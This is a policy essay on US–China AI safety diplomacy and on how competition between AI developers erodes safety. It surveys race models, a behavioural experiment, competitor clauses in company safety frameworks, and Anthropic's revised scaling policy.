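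On 10 November Bessent described the plan in more detail in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences and would keep competing.

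An exchange of testing methods would do more for safety than a telephone line used only after something has gone wrong. It may also be hard to reconcile with what Trump told reporters in September, quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The exchange would not strictly contradict him, because officials can share a test without sharing the model it tests. But from a good test of cyberattack skills, the other side can learn which skills the test's makers have learned to look for.

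Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been able to rent through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The United States was offering to discuss the dangers of Chinese models while trying to make it harder for China to build better ones.

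That is consistent if American officials think China's progress is itself one of the dangers. Bessent made this argument after the trip, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. On this view, safety dialogues and chip restrictions serve the same purpose. Chinese officials are unlikely to agree, and they have less reason to share their methods with a government that treats their success as a threat.

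### Human control of military decisions

The result of the Shenzhen meeting that attracted the most attention came from Bessent's account alone. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

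The Chinese account is more general and does not mention the military. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The understanding may be a real agreement that both sides preferred to leave unwritten, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one.

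Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls a precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a much wider rule, but the article points out that he left open whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. If advance approval were enough, an army could hand almost all the decisions in a battle to machines once a person had approved the operation.

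Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That would be plausible for nuclear weapons, since neither side gains much by letting a machine launch them, but speed matters in ordinary combat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He supported clear limits because he expected commanders under pressure to rely on whatever AI recommends.

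An army that waits for human approval may lose an exchange with an enemy that doesn't. Each side therefore has a reason to accept a rule requiring human approval only if the other keeps it, but neither can easily see inside the other's command systems to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Until they do, each government will fear a faster enemy about as much as it did before Shenzhen.

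Other military talks had progressed further by early December. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements among American officials slowed progress. The article did not mention AI in its account of the talks. Xinhua, reporting from Shenzhen, did not say that the channel for AI incidents was working or that the two sides had exchanged any testing methods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

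### Where fear of rivals sets the limit

Fear of exclusion best explains attendance by states that were behind in some respect. China was outside the network of AI safety institutes, India had no frontier developer, and Britain had no vote on the European rules. The United States led in models and had less to fear from being absent, so it could choose which texts to sign. It signed in Delhi but refused in Paris. Britain also refused in Paris, which does not fit this explanation well because Britain had reason to fear exclusion.

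The American lead is also Trump's stated reason for refusing limits. Weeks before the September summit, he asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead over China of at least a year and perhaps two. That is longer than the seven-month average Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

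If Trump's only motive were fear of being overtaken, he could allow some caution with a lead that large. He may think the lead is less secure than he says. He may also want it for its own sake, or for the growth he expects from the technology, which he calls "almost completely good". His statements support all three explanations.

Whether fear of falling behind explains opposition to a limit also depends on whom the limit would bind. A rule that slowed only American companies would help China catch up, and that fear is reason enough to reject it. A freeze that bound both countries would leave the United States ahead, so American leaders would reject it out of fear only if they believed China would cheat. Otherwise, their objection has more to do with the benefits they hope to get from faster AI than with fear of losing to a rival.

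China is in nearly the opposite position, because a mutual freeze would fix it in second place. It already objects to the chip rules as an attempt to keep it there. Its leaders have pressed for fast development and wide use of AI at home. At the White House in September, Xi accepted competition within bounds and called for "a race of catching up with one another", according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). Such a race would naturally appeal to a country that is behind.

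Beijing has been less blunt than Washington about whether it would slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He had an interest in saying so, because it meant the United States was not alone in refusing to slow down. Xinhua's reports of the September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting contain neither a refusal nor an offer to slow down. Xi's demand for human control does not show which China would choose, since a country can keep people in charge of its AI and still build it as fast as it can.

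## The argument that a race erodes safety

Competition could make AI more dangerous even if every developer were cautious by nature. The argument has four premises:

1. The first developer to build sufficiently advanced AI gains much more than the second.
2. Safety work slows a developer down.
3. A disaster harms all the rivals, but only the winner gets the prize.
4. No rival can bind the others to a limit.

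A developer that tests a model for another month risks losing the race to a rival, and it alone bears that risk. The lower risk of disaster benefits its rivals as much as itself. It therefore has reason to stop testing sooner than the developers would if they decided together. Its rivals have the same reason, and the faster they go, the more a developer risks by testing for another month. They all end up with less safety than they would jointly choose, though not necessarily with none.

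A developer in this position would be right to fear falling behind. Formal models can show how much that fear would reduce safety under given assumptions, but finding out whether executives feel it or act on it requires laboratory experiments and the record of what companies have done.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a simple model that later researchers have extended. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

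A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.7, Team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, it would score 0.1. B could beat that score with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting A win would give B only 0.3, because A's AI would succeed with probability 0.6 and its success would be worth 0.5 to B. So B would choose the lower safety level, and A would have to reduce its own to stay ahead.

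The cutting stops when A's safety reaches 0.4. B could then win only with a safety below 0.2, which would be worth less to B than the 0.2 it expects from letting A win (0.4 × 0.5). A therefore builds AI first, with a 60% chance of disaster. More generally, the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is the gap between the two best teams' capabilities.

If enmity rises to 1, A's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, A chooses complete safety. A closer rival has the same effect as greater enmity. With enmity at 0.5, raising B's capability from 0.5 to 0.6 also raises the chance of disaster to 80%. A leader whose rival is far enough behind takes no risk.

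The table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities and calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

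More teams make the race more dangerous here mainly because their capabilities are closer together. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is a third of the whole range of capability with two teams but only a sixth with five, so the leader has less room for caution.

The danger falls if capability matters more than corner-cutting. Raising μ from 1 to 4, so that capability can outweigh any advantage from cutting corners on safety, lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 12% for two fully informed teams with an enmity of 0.5. Extra teams can slightly reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. The chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

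Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is just ahead or just behind can tell how much it would gain from a small cut in safety. Developers today know a good deal about one another's capability, because they can follow one another's public models week by week. Forums where they exchange warnings about new capabilities could make a race more dangerous by giving them more of this information, but might also make it safer by building trust and so reducing enmity.

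Enmity depends partly on how much a team loses when another team wins, and an agreement could change that. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the two teams above pledge 60% of the prize and value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. Team A's safety rises to 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. This works only if the teams believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with that much power might be able to obstruct the courts.

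### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In that model, a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety it chooses. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead give each company a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, which they call doom, but slows the company down.

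If the same total budget is divided among more companies, more of it goes to speed. One reason is that a company's safety spending protects the world only if that company finishes first. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the winner's precautions. A company's chance of finishing first falls from a half with two equal companies to a tenth with ten. Each company therefore gets less from its own safety spending as the field grows, but it still needs speed to have any chance of winning.

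When the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does it. Suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every company 10, including those that stayed out. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the winner's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give them all 0. But if a company drops out while the others continue, its expected value is −6, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning, so it does better by staying in. The numbers are invented, and the −6 is calculated on the assumption that one company's departure would not make the race any safer.

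Dziuda gave the same explanation in the UChicago Harris policy school's description of the paper (2026), saying that companies race because others are racing and that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, though a wish to hold back competitors could explain that too.

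Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner in this model, but they don't always make it more dangerous. If there are few enough companies for AGI to have a positive expected value, a company with a larger budget can increase both its speed and its safety, and the risk of catastrophe at arrival can fall. With more companies, a larger budget raises that risk. A government that limits computing power to slow the race could therefore make the outcome less safe if only two or three companies were competing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would leave society relying on very few companies.

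### How much of the speed comes from the contest

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which, unlike these two models, estimates how long development would take. It models three developers during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers complete this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value.

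Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Total computing power doubles every six months. Having a model of a given capability is dangerous, as is moving to a stronger one, and both dangers grow as models improve. Researchers also learn more about safety over time, which reduces both dangers at every later stage. If developers slow down, researchers know more by the time the most dangerous models arrive, but everyone lives with each model for longer.

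Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, and converts it into a probability of catastrophe with the formula 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity. He then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce H before a developer would accept it. He calls this figure the hurdle. For a racing developer it is

N × [r + κπ(N − 1)/N]

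where N is the number of developers, r is what a month's delay costs because of impatience for profit, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning the prize.

The main case assumes three developers (N = 3), impatience of 0.25% a month (r), and a prize equal to half the industry's value. It sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Each month saved is then worth 2.75% to a developer, with 0.25% from impatience and 2.5% from better odds. Because a developer bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and its rivals bear the rest, it will delay by a month only if this reduces the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

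A common rule changes both parts of the calculation. If all three developers slow down together, nobody's odds of winning the prize change, and they count the whole hazard instead of a third of it. They should then accept any month of delay that reduces the hazard by more than 0.25%. The table shows the effect of each change alone. Gan doesn't report the length of the period for the top-right case, but his formula gives about 37 months.

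| | Each developer counts a third of the hazard it adds | Each developer counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Arriving early helps win the prize** | Hurdle 8.3%; 50% of computing on research; 18 months; 75% chance of catastrophe | Hurdle 2.75%; 3.1% on research; about 37 months; 33% |
| **Arriving early makes no difference** | Hurdle 0.75%; 0.33% on research; 55 months; 12% | Hurdle 0.25%; 0.06% on research; 69 months; 6% |

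The chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing (top left) and 6% under the common rule (bottom right), a gap of 69 percentage points. If the contest for the prize is ended first, the chance falls to 12%. That removes 63 points, or 91% of the gap, and making developers count the whole hazard removes the other six. If developers are first made to count the hazard they impose on others, the chance falls to 33%, and ending the contest then removes 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

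The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Removing either force first therefore also removes the extra speed that the two produced together, so there is no single percentage of the race that is due to competition.

In the model, fear of losing the prize does a great deal of damage because the developers don't bear all the harm their haste causes. If they did, the same fear would lead them to devote 3.1% of their computing to research instead of 50%.

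### What the 18 months rest on

The 18 months are an assumption. Gan took that figure and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He also assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for research, and set κ at whatever value made that choice rational. The model therefore calculates how much developers would have to care about winning to race this fast, and how much more slowly they would go under a common rule. It doesn't predict that they will race this fast. Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates.

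The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second, an average of 44%. Most of the gap then comes from the hazard developers impose on one another. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and that hazard are enough to push developers past the assumed speed, even without a contest.

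Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, which is below that limit. He argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, while theirs also covers futures without one. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much higher his figure should be. Someone who thinks the danger is modest could accept every equation in the paper and still conclude that competition explains little of the speed.

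The 69 months depend on another strong assumption, that researchers keep learning about safety while capability research almost stops. In the model, half of the usual safety learning continues even with no computing set aside for it. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, delay would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing, which is close to a pause. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, well below 75% but well above 6%.

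The risk also rises with the number of developers. Two would take about 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would race at the maximum speed the model allows and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that extra developers add no danger at a given pace. If each new developer brings its own hazard, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

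One developer achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a company that convincingly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with the rest of their companies' value.

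More safety research also reduces risk less than it seems to, because it makes moving fast less dangerous and developers respond by speeding up. Gan applies this to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the Accord led every developer to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%.

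He also finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger created by its own research. Real open-weight releases fall far short of this because they come late and leave much of the research secret. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Whether the winner gains so much

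Much of the money in AI is invested in the expectation of a large payoff. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. Such a contest leads companies to invest more than the benefits to society justify.

Since GPT-4, leads on Epoch's index have typically lasted only about seven weeks, so companies have evidently survived coming second for a while. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, racing increases the risk for a smaller gain than its supporters expect.

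When Gan halves κ, the strength of the link between speed and winning, racing developers reduce their research from 50% to 8% of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Customers who can easily switch to a later and better model would have roughly this effect.

But frequent changes of lead also show that the rivals are close together, and in the Armstrong model the leader cuts safety because a rival is close. Past leads may also be a poor guide to future ones. If AI comes to do most AI research, a seven-week lead could grow instead of disappearing. No one has observed that stage, so a developer that expects it can keep believing that winning the race will be decisive, however often the rankings change.

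### Whether safety costs speed

Some safety work also makes a product better, such as training a model to report honestly on what it has done. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the Armstrong model, similarly argued that teams have some incentive to be safe because otherwise their systems won't work well in the real world.

A small change to the two-team example shows how much this helps. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down because it also improves the product. Team B would then never go below 0.3, since it would gain nothing. Team A could raise its safety from 0.4 to almost 0.5 and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 50%. The teams would still compete by cutting any safety work that slows them down.

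How much safety companies provide for commercial reasons depends on their customers. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, notes that users may demand more or less safety depending on how a company makes money. A bank that lets an agent move money will probably want stricter controls than someone who uses a chatbot for entertainment. Neither can easily tell whether the developer has tested for a rare failure that no customer has encountered. Even safeguards that customers can see may be expensive, as OpenAI's new monitoring was.

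The premise is therefore true of only some safety work. Competitive pressure should do the most damage to work that takes time and that buyers can't see, such as looking for dangers that appear only in unreleased models. A company under that pressure could make its products more reliable while becoming less prepared for a catastrophe.

### Whether the disaster is shared

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a larger potential catastrophe would not give rivals more reason to slow down. If a catastrophe would harm a developer equally whether it or its rival deployed AGI first, the loss does not affect the developer's decision, however large it is. The decision then depends on the prize, which only the first to deploy can win.

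The risk cancels out only if it is the same whoever goes first. A developer that thinks its rival is careless has even more reason to hurry, because it believes its own victory would be safer. But a developer has some reason to wait if it knows that its own haste adds to the danger. Gan's developers know this, so a higher hazard slows them down even though they count only a third of it.

Many accidents also do more harm to the company that causes them than to its rivals. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, exposed OpenAI to possible claims for damages. The premise is weaker wherever lawsuits, lost customers or resignations give a developer a private reason for caution. These consequences deter only accidents that leave courts and customers in place to respond, so the premise holds almost completely for a loss of control over AI that ended civilisation.

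### Repeated meetings, and when regulation pays

Developers in a race meet the same rivals repeatedly, so if one cuts corners, the others can respond by doing the same. That prospect may be enough to keep everyone careful without an outside authority. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tested this in *To regulate or not* by simulating a race that lasts many rounds. The simulated developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. Their options are to always be safe, to never be safe, or to begin safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

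An unsafe developer moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers also earn something each round from their existing products. The results depend on whether those earnings or the final prize matters more.

In a short race, nearly all of a developer's payoff comes from the prize, so the table of average payoffs per round leaves out the small earnings along the way. It uses one of the paper's examples, in which unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, and a careful developer needs 100 rounds to finish a race for a prize of 10,000.

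| Risk of a setback if unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and about 0 | Costs more than it saves |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and about 0 | Helps |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and about 0 | Changes little |

When cutting corners carries a 60% risk of a setback, both developers would do better if both were careful than if both cut corners, but each could raise its payoff from 50 to 60 by cutting corners while the other was careful. Unsafe behaviour then spreads as developers imitate each other, and a rule that stopped it would raise everyone's payoff. At 90%, setbacks are so frequent that careful developers earn more on average, and others copy them without a rule. At 20%, cutting corners is worth the risk, and a rule against it would only delay the benefits.

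If an unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, that range is 33% to 78%. With more than two developers, the upper limit rises and regulation helps over a wider range, because a larger group is more likely to contain a developer that cuts corners and wins.

A strategy of copying a rival's last move doesn't change these limits. In a short race, a developer that cuts corners gains an early lead that its rivals can't undo by retaliating later. The threat of retaliation matters more in a long race, where developers earn most of their income along the way and a setback would cost them a great deal. Careful strategies then spread by themselves, and those that retaliate do better than unconditional safety when developers who cut corners are unlikely to be caught. Han and colleagues also find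 that in some long races developers are so cautious that a regulator could raise their average earnings by watching them less closely.

Real AI companies are in a race with features of both the long and the short kind. Anthropic already earns a large income from the models it sells, as in a long race. But its valuation is based on much larger expected gains, and a company that expects those gains within two or three years has more reason to treat the race as short. Rivals also can't retaliate unless they notice a company cutting corners, which is hard to see from outside. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two companies that are level in the race can both pause if they have not gone too far beyond what is safe.

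The cases in which regulation does more harm than good depend on whose losses are counted. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race. In a short race, their limits stay the same even if a setback also affects other developers. At a 20% risk of a setback, two unsafe developers each gain 10 more per round than two safe ones. If each setback also did outsiders more than 50 units of harm on the same scale, the expected harm would exceed that gain, and a rule requiring safety would be worth having.

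## What happens to safety practice when developers fear falling behind

In race models, developers cut safety because the assumptions make it advantageous. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in the same position to see what they would do. Han also co-wrote *To regulate or not*, which simulates long and short races.

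### An experiment with paid participants

The 340 people who completed the experiment played online in pairs, each as a company racing the other to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

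The winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk grew with their share of unsafe moves. For a player who made only unsafe moves, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

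The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players made unsafe moves 64% of the time. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. In the later group, 69% of players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always moved safely, a single unsafe move was enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. Players in every group therefore had good reason to take some risk.

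After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. If that move was unsafe, the odds of a player choosing an unsafe move next were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.86, all p ≤ 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe move half the time would choose it 65% to 70% of the time.

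The preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair of players to have its own general level of unsafe play, gives a smaller estimate that falls just short of significance (coefficient 0.28, p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response may therefore reflect some pairs playing less safely throughout, with neither player reacting much from one round to the next.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker still. In the fullest model, it holds clearly only when both players have just made safe choices. The table is calculated from that model's coefficients.

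| What happened in the last round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each extra step a player is ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players moved safely | 26% lower |
| Only the rival moved unsafely | 7% lower |
| Only the player moved unsafely | 19% higher |
| Both players moved unsafely | 23% higher |

The first figure is barely significant (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model leaves out each player's first move (−0.238, p = 0.113). The other three are sums of several uncertain estimates. In simpler models that average over the four situations, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, though not significantly. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people inclined to make them would often be in front, which could hide an effect of falling behind.

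Even a firm result would not show that those players were afraid, because a calm player who calculated the payoffs would also have chosen the unsafe move. It earned more in every round, and only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked little by choosing it.

The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less careful, because everyone in it had a rival. Unlike AI companies, the players could harm only themselves, and they saw each rival's choice on the screen, whereas a company can rarely tell how carefully another has tested a model. The experiment offers modest support for the idea that people who watch a rival take a risk become more willing to take one themselves.

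### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

Several companies have reserved the right to respond to their rivals in a similar way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, covers the thirteen safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

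| Company and version | How rivals' models enter the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with high or critical capability and no comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might adjust security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
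| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond other public research or tools |

The first three are full competitor clauses. The other three measure danger relative to what is already available, which can have the same result even though they don't mention lowering a safeguard.

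OpenAI attached the strictest conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

Most of these clauses were added to existing policies. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind added one in its second framework, in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April. These changes could reflect growing anxiety about rivals, but the companies may also have copied an idea that seemed sensible.

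Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that if a rival had already released an equally capable model without safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. OpenAI justified its clause by writing that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Neither mentioned the disadvantage of being slower than a careless rival, which Williams and colleagues suggest may also worry companies.

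A company would first have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the danger threshold to use such a clause responsibly. Developers find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could not tell whether the model needed them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated.

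The company would then have to show that the rival's safeguards were weaker. Some safeguards work before release and leave no visible trace, and companies keep others secret. Two companies may also use different methods that protect equally well. A company that can't see a rival's safeguards may conclude that the rival has none.

Finally, the developer must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total danger. Whether it can show this depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may not know which model is unguarded, may find it hard to run, or may get more from two unguarded models than from one. Accidents tend to increase with the number of people exposed, so dangerous medical advice from chatbots does more damage if a second company with millions of users also allows it. The developer's argument is weakest for loss of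 control. If one unguarded model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second like it raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could slide. One careless developer could prompt all the others to lower their safeguards at about the same time, in a race to the bottom. Or several companies could each accept a seemingly small increase in risk. As a hypothetical example, if five companies in turn each accepted a 10% increase over the level they found, the total risk would end up 61% higher.

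OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would slow such a slide, because OpenAI could approach the least careful company's level but not go below it. The law might also discourage the slide, because a company that has introduced a safeguard and then removed it can hardly tell a court that it did not foresee the danger. Williams and colleagues argue only about what the wording permits, and they give no example of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses.

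### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a third version. The company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if the safeguards were not ready. The new version dropped that promise.

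The old promise was less firm than it sounded, because a footnote to it contained the competitor clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models was once part of Anthropic's own plans and is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

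Three commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
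| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" only if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically, probably because AI was doing the research.

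The table has no row for a competitor that has such a model and poor safeguards, so Anthropic promises no delay in the situation where a race would be most dangerous. Since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but this doesn't commit it to pausing. The first row may also rarely apply, because the lead among public models has usually passed to another company within weeks, and a company would need unusually good information to be sure that nobody else was close.

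Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards were beyond what any company could do alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

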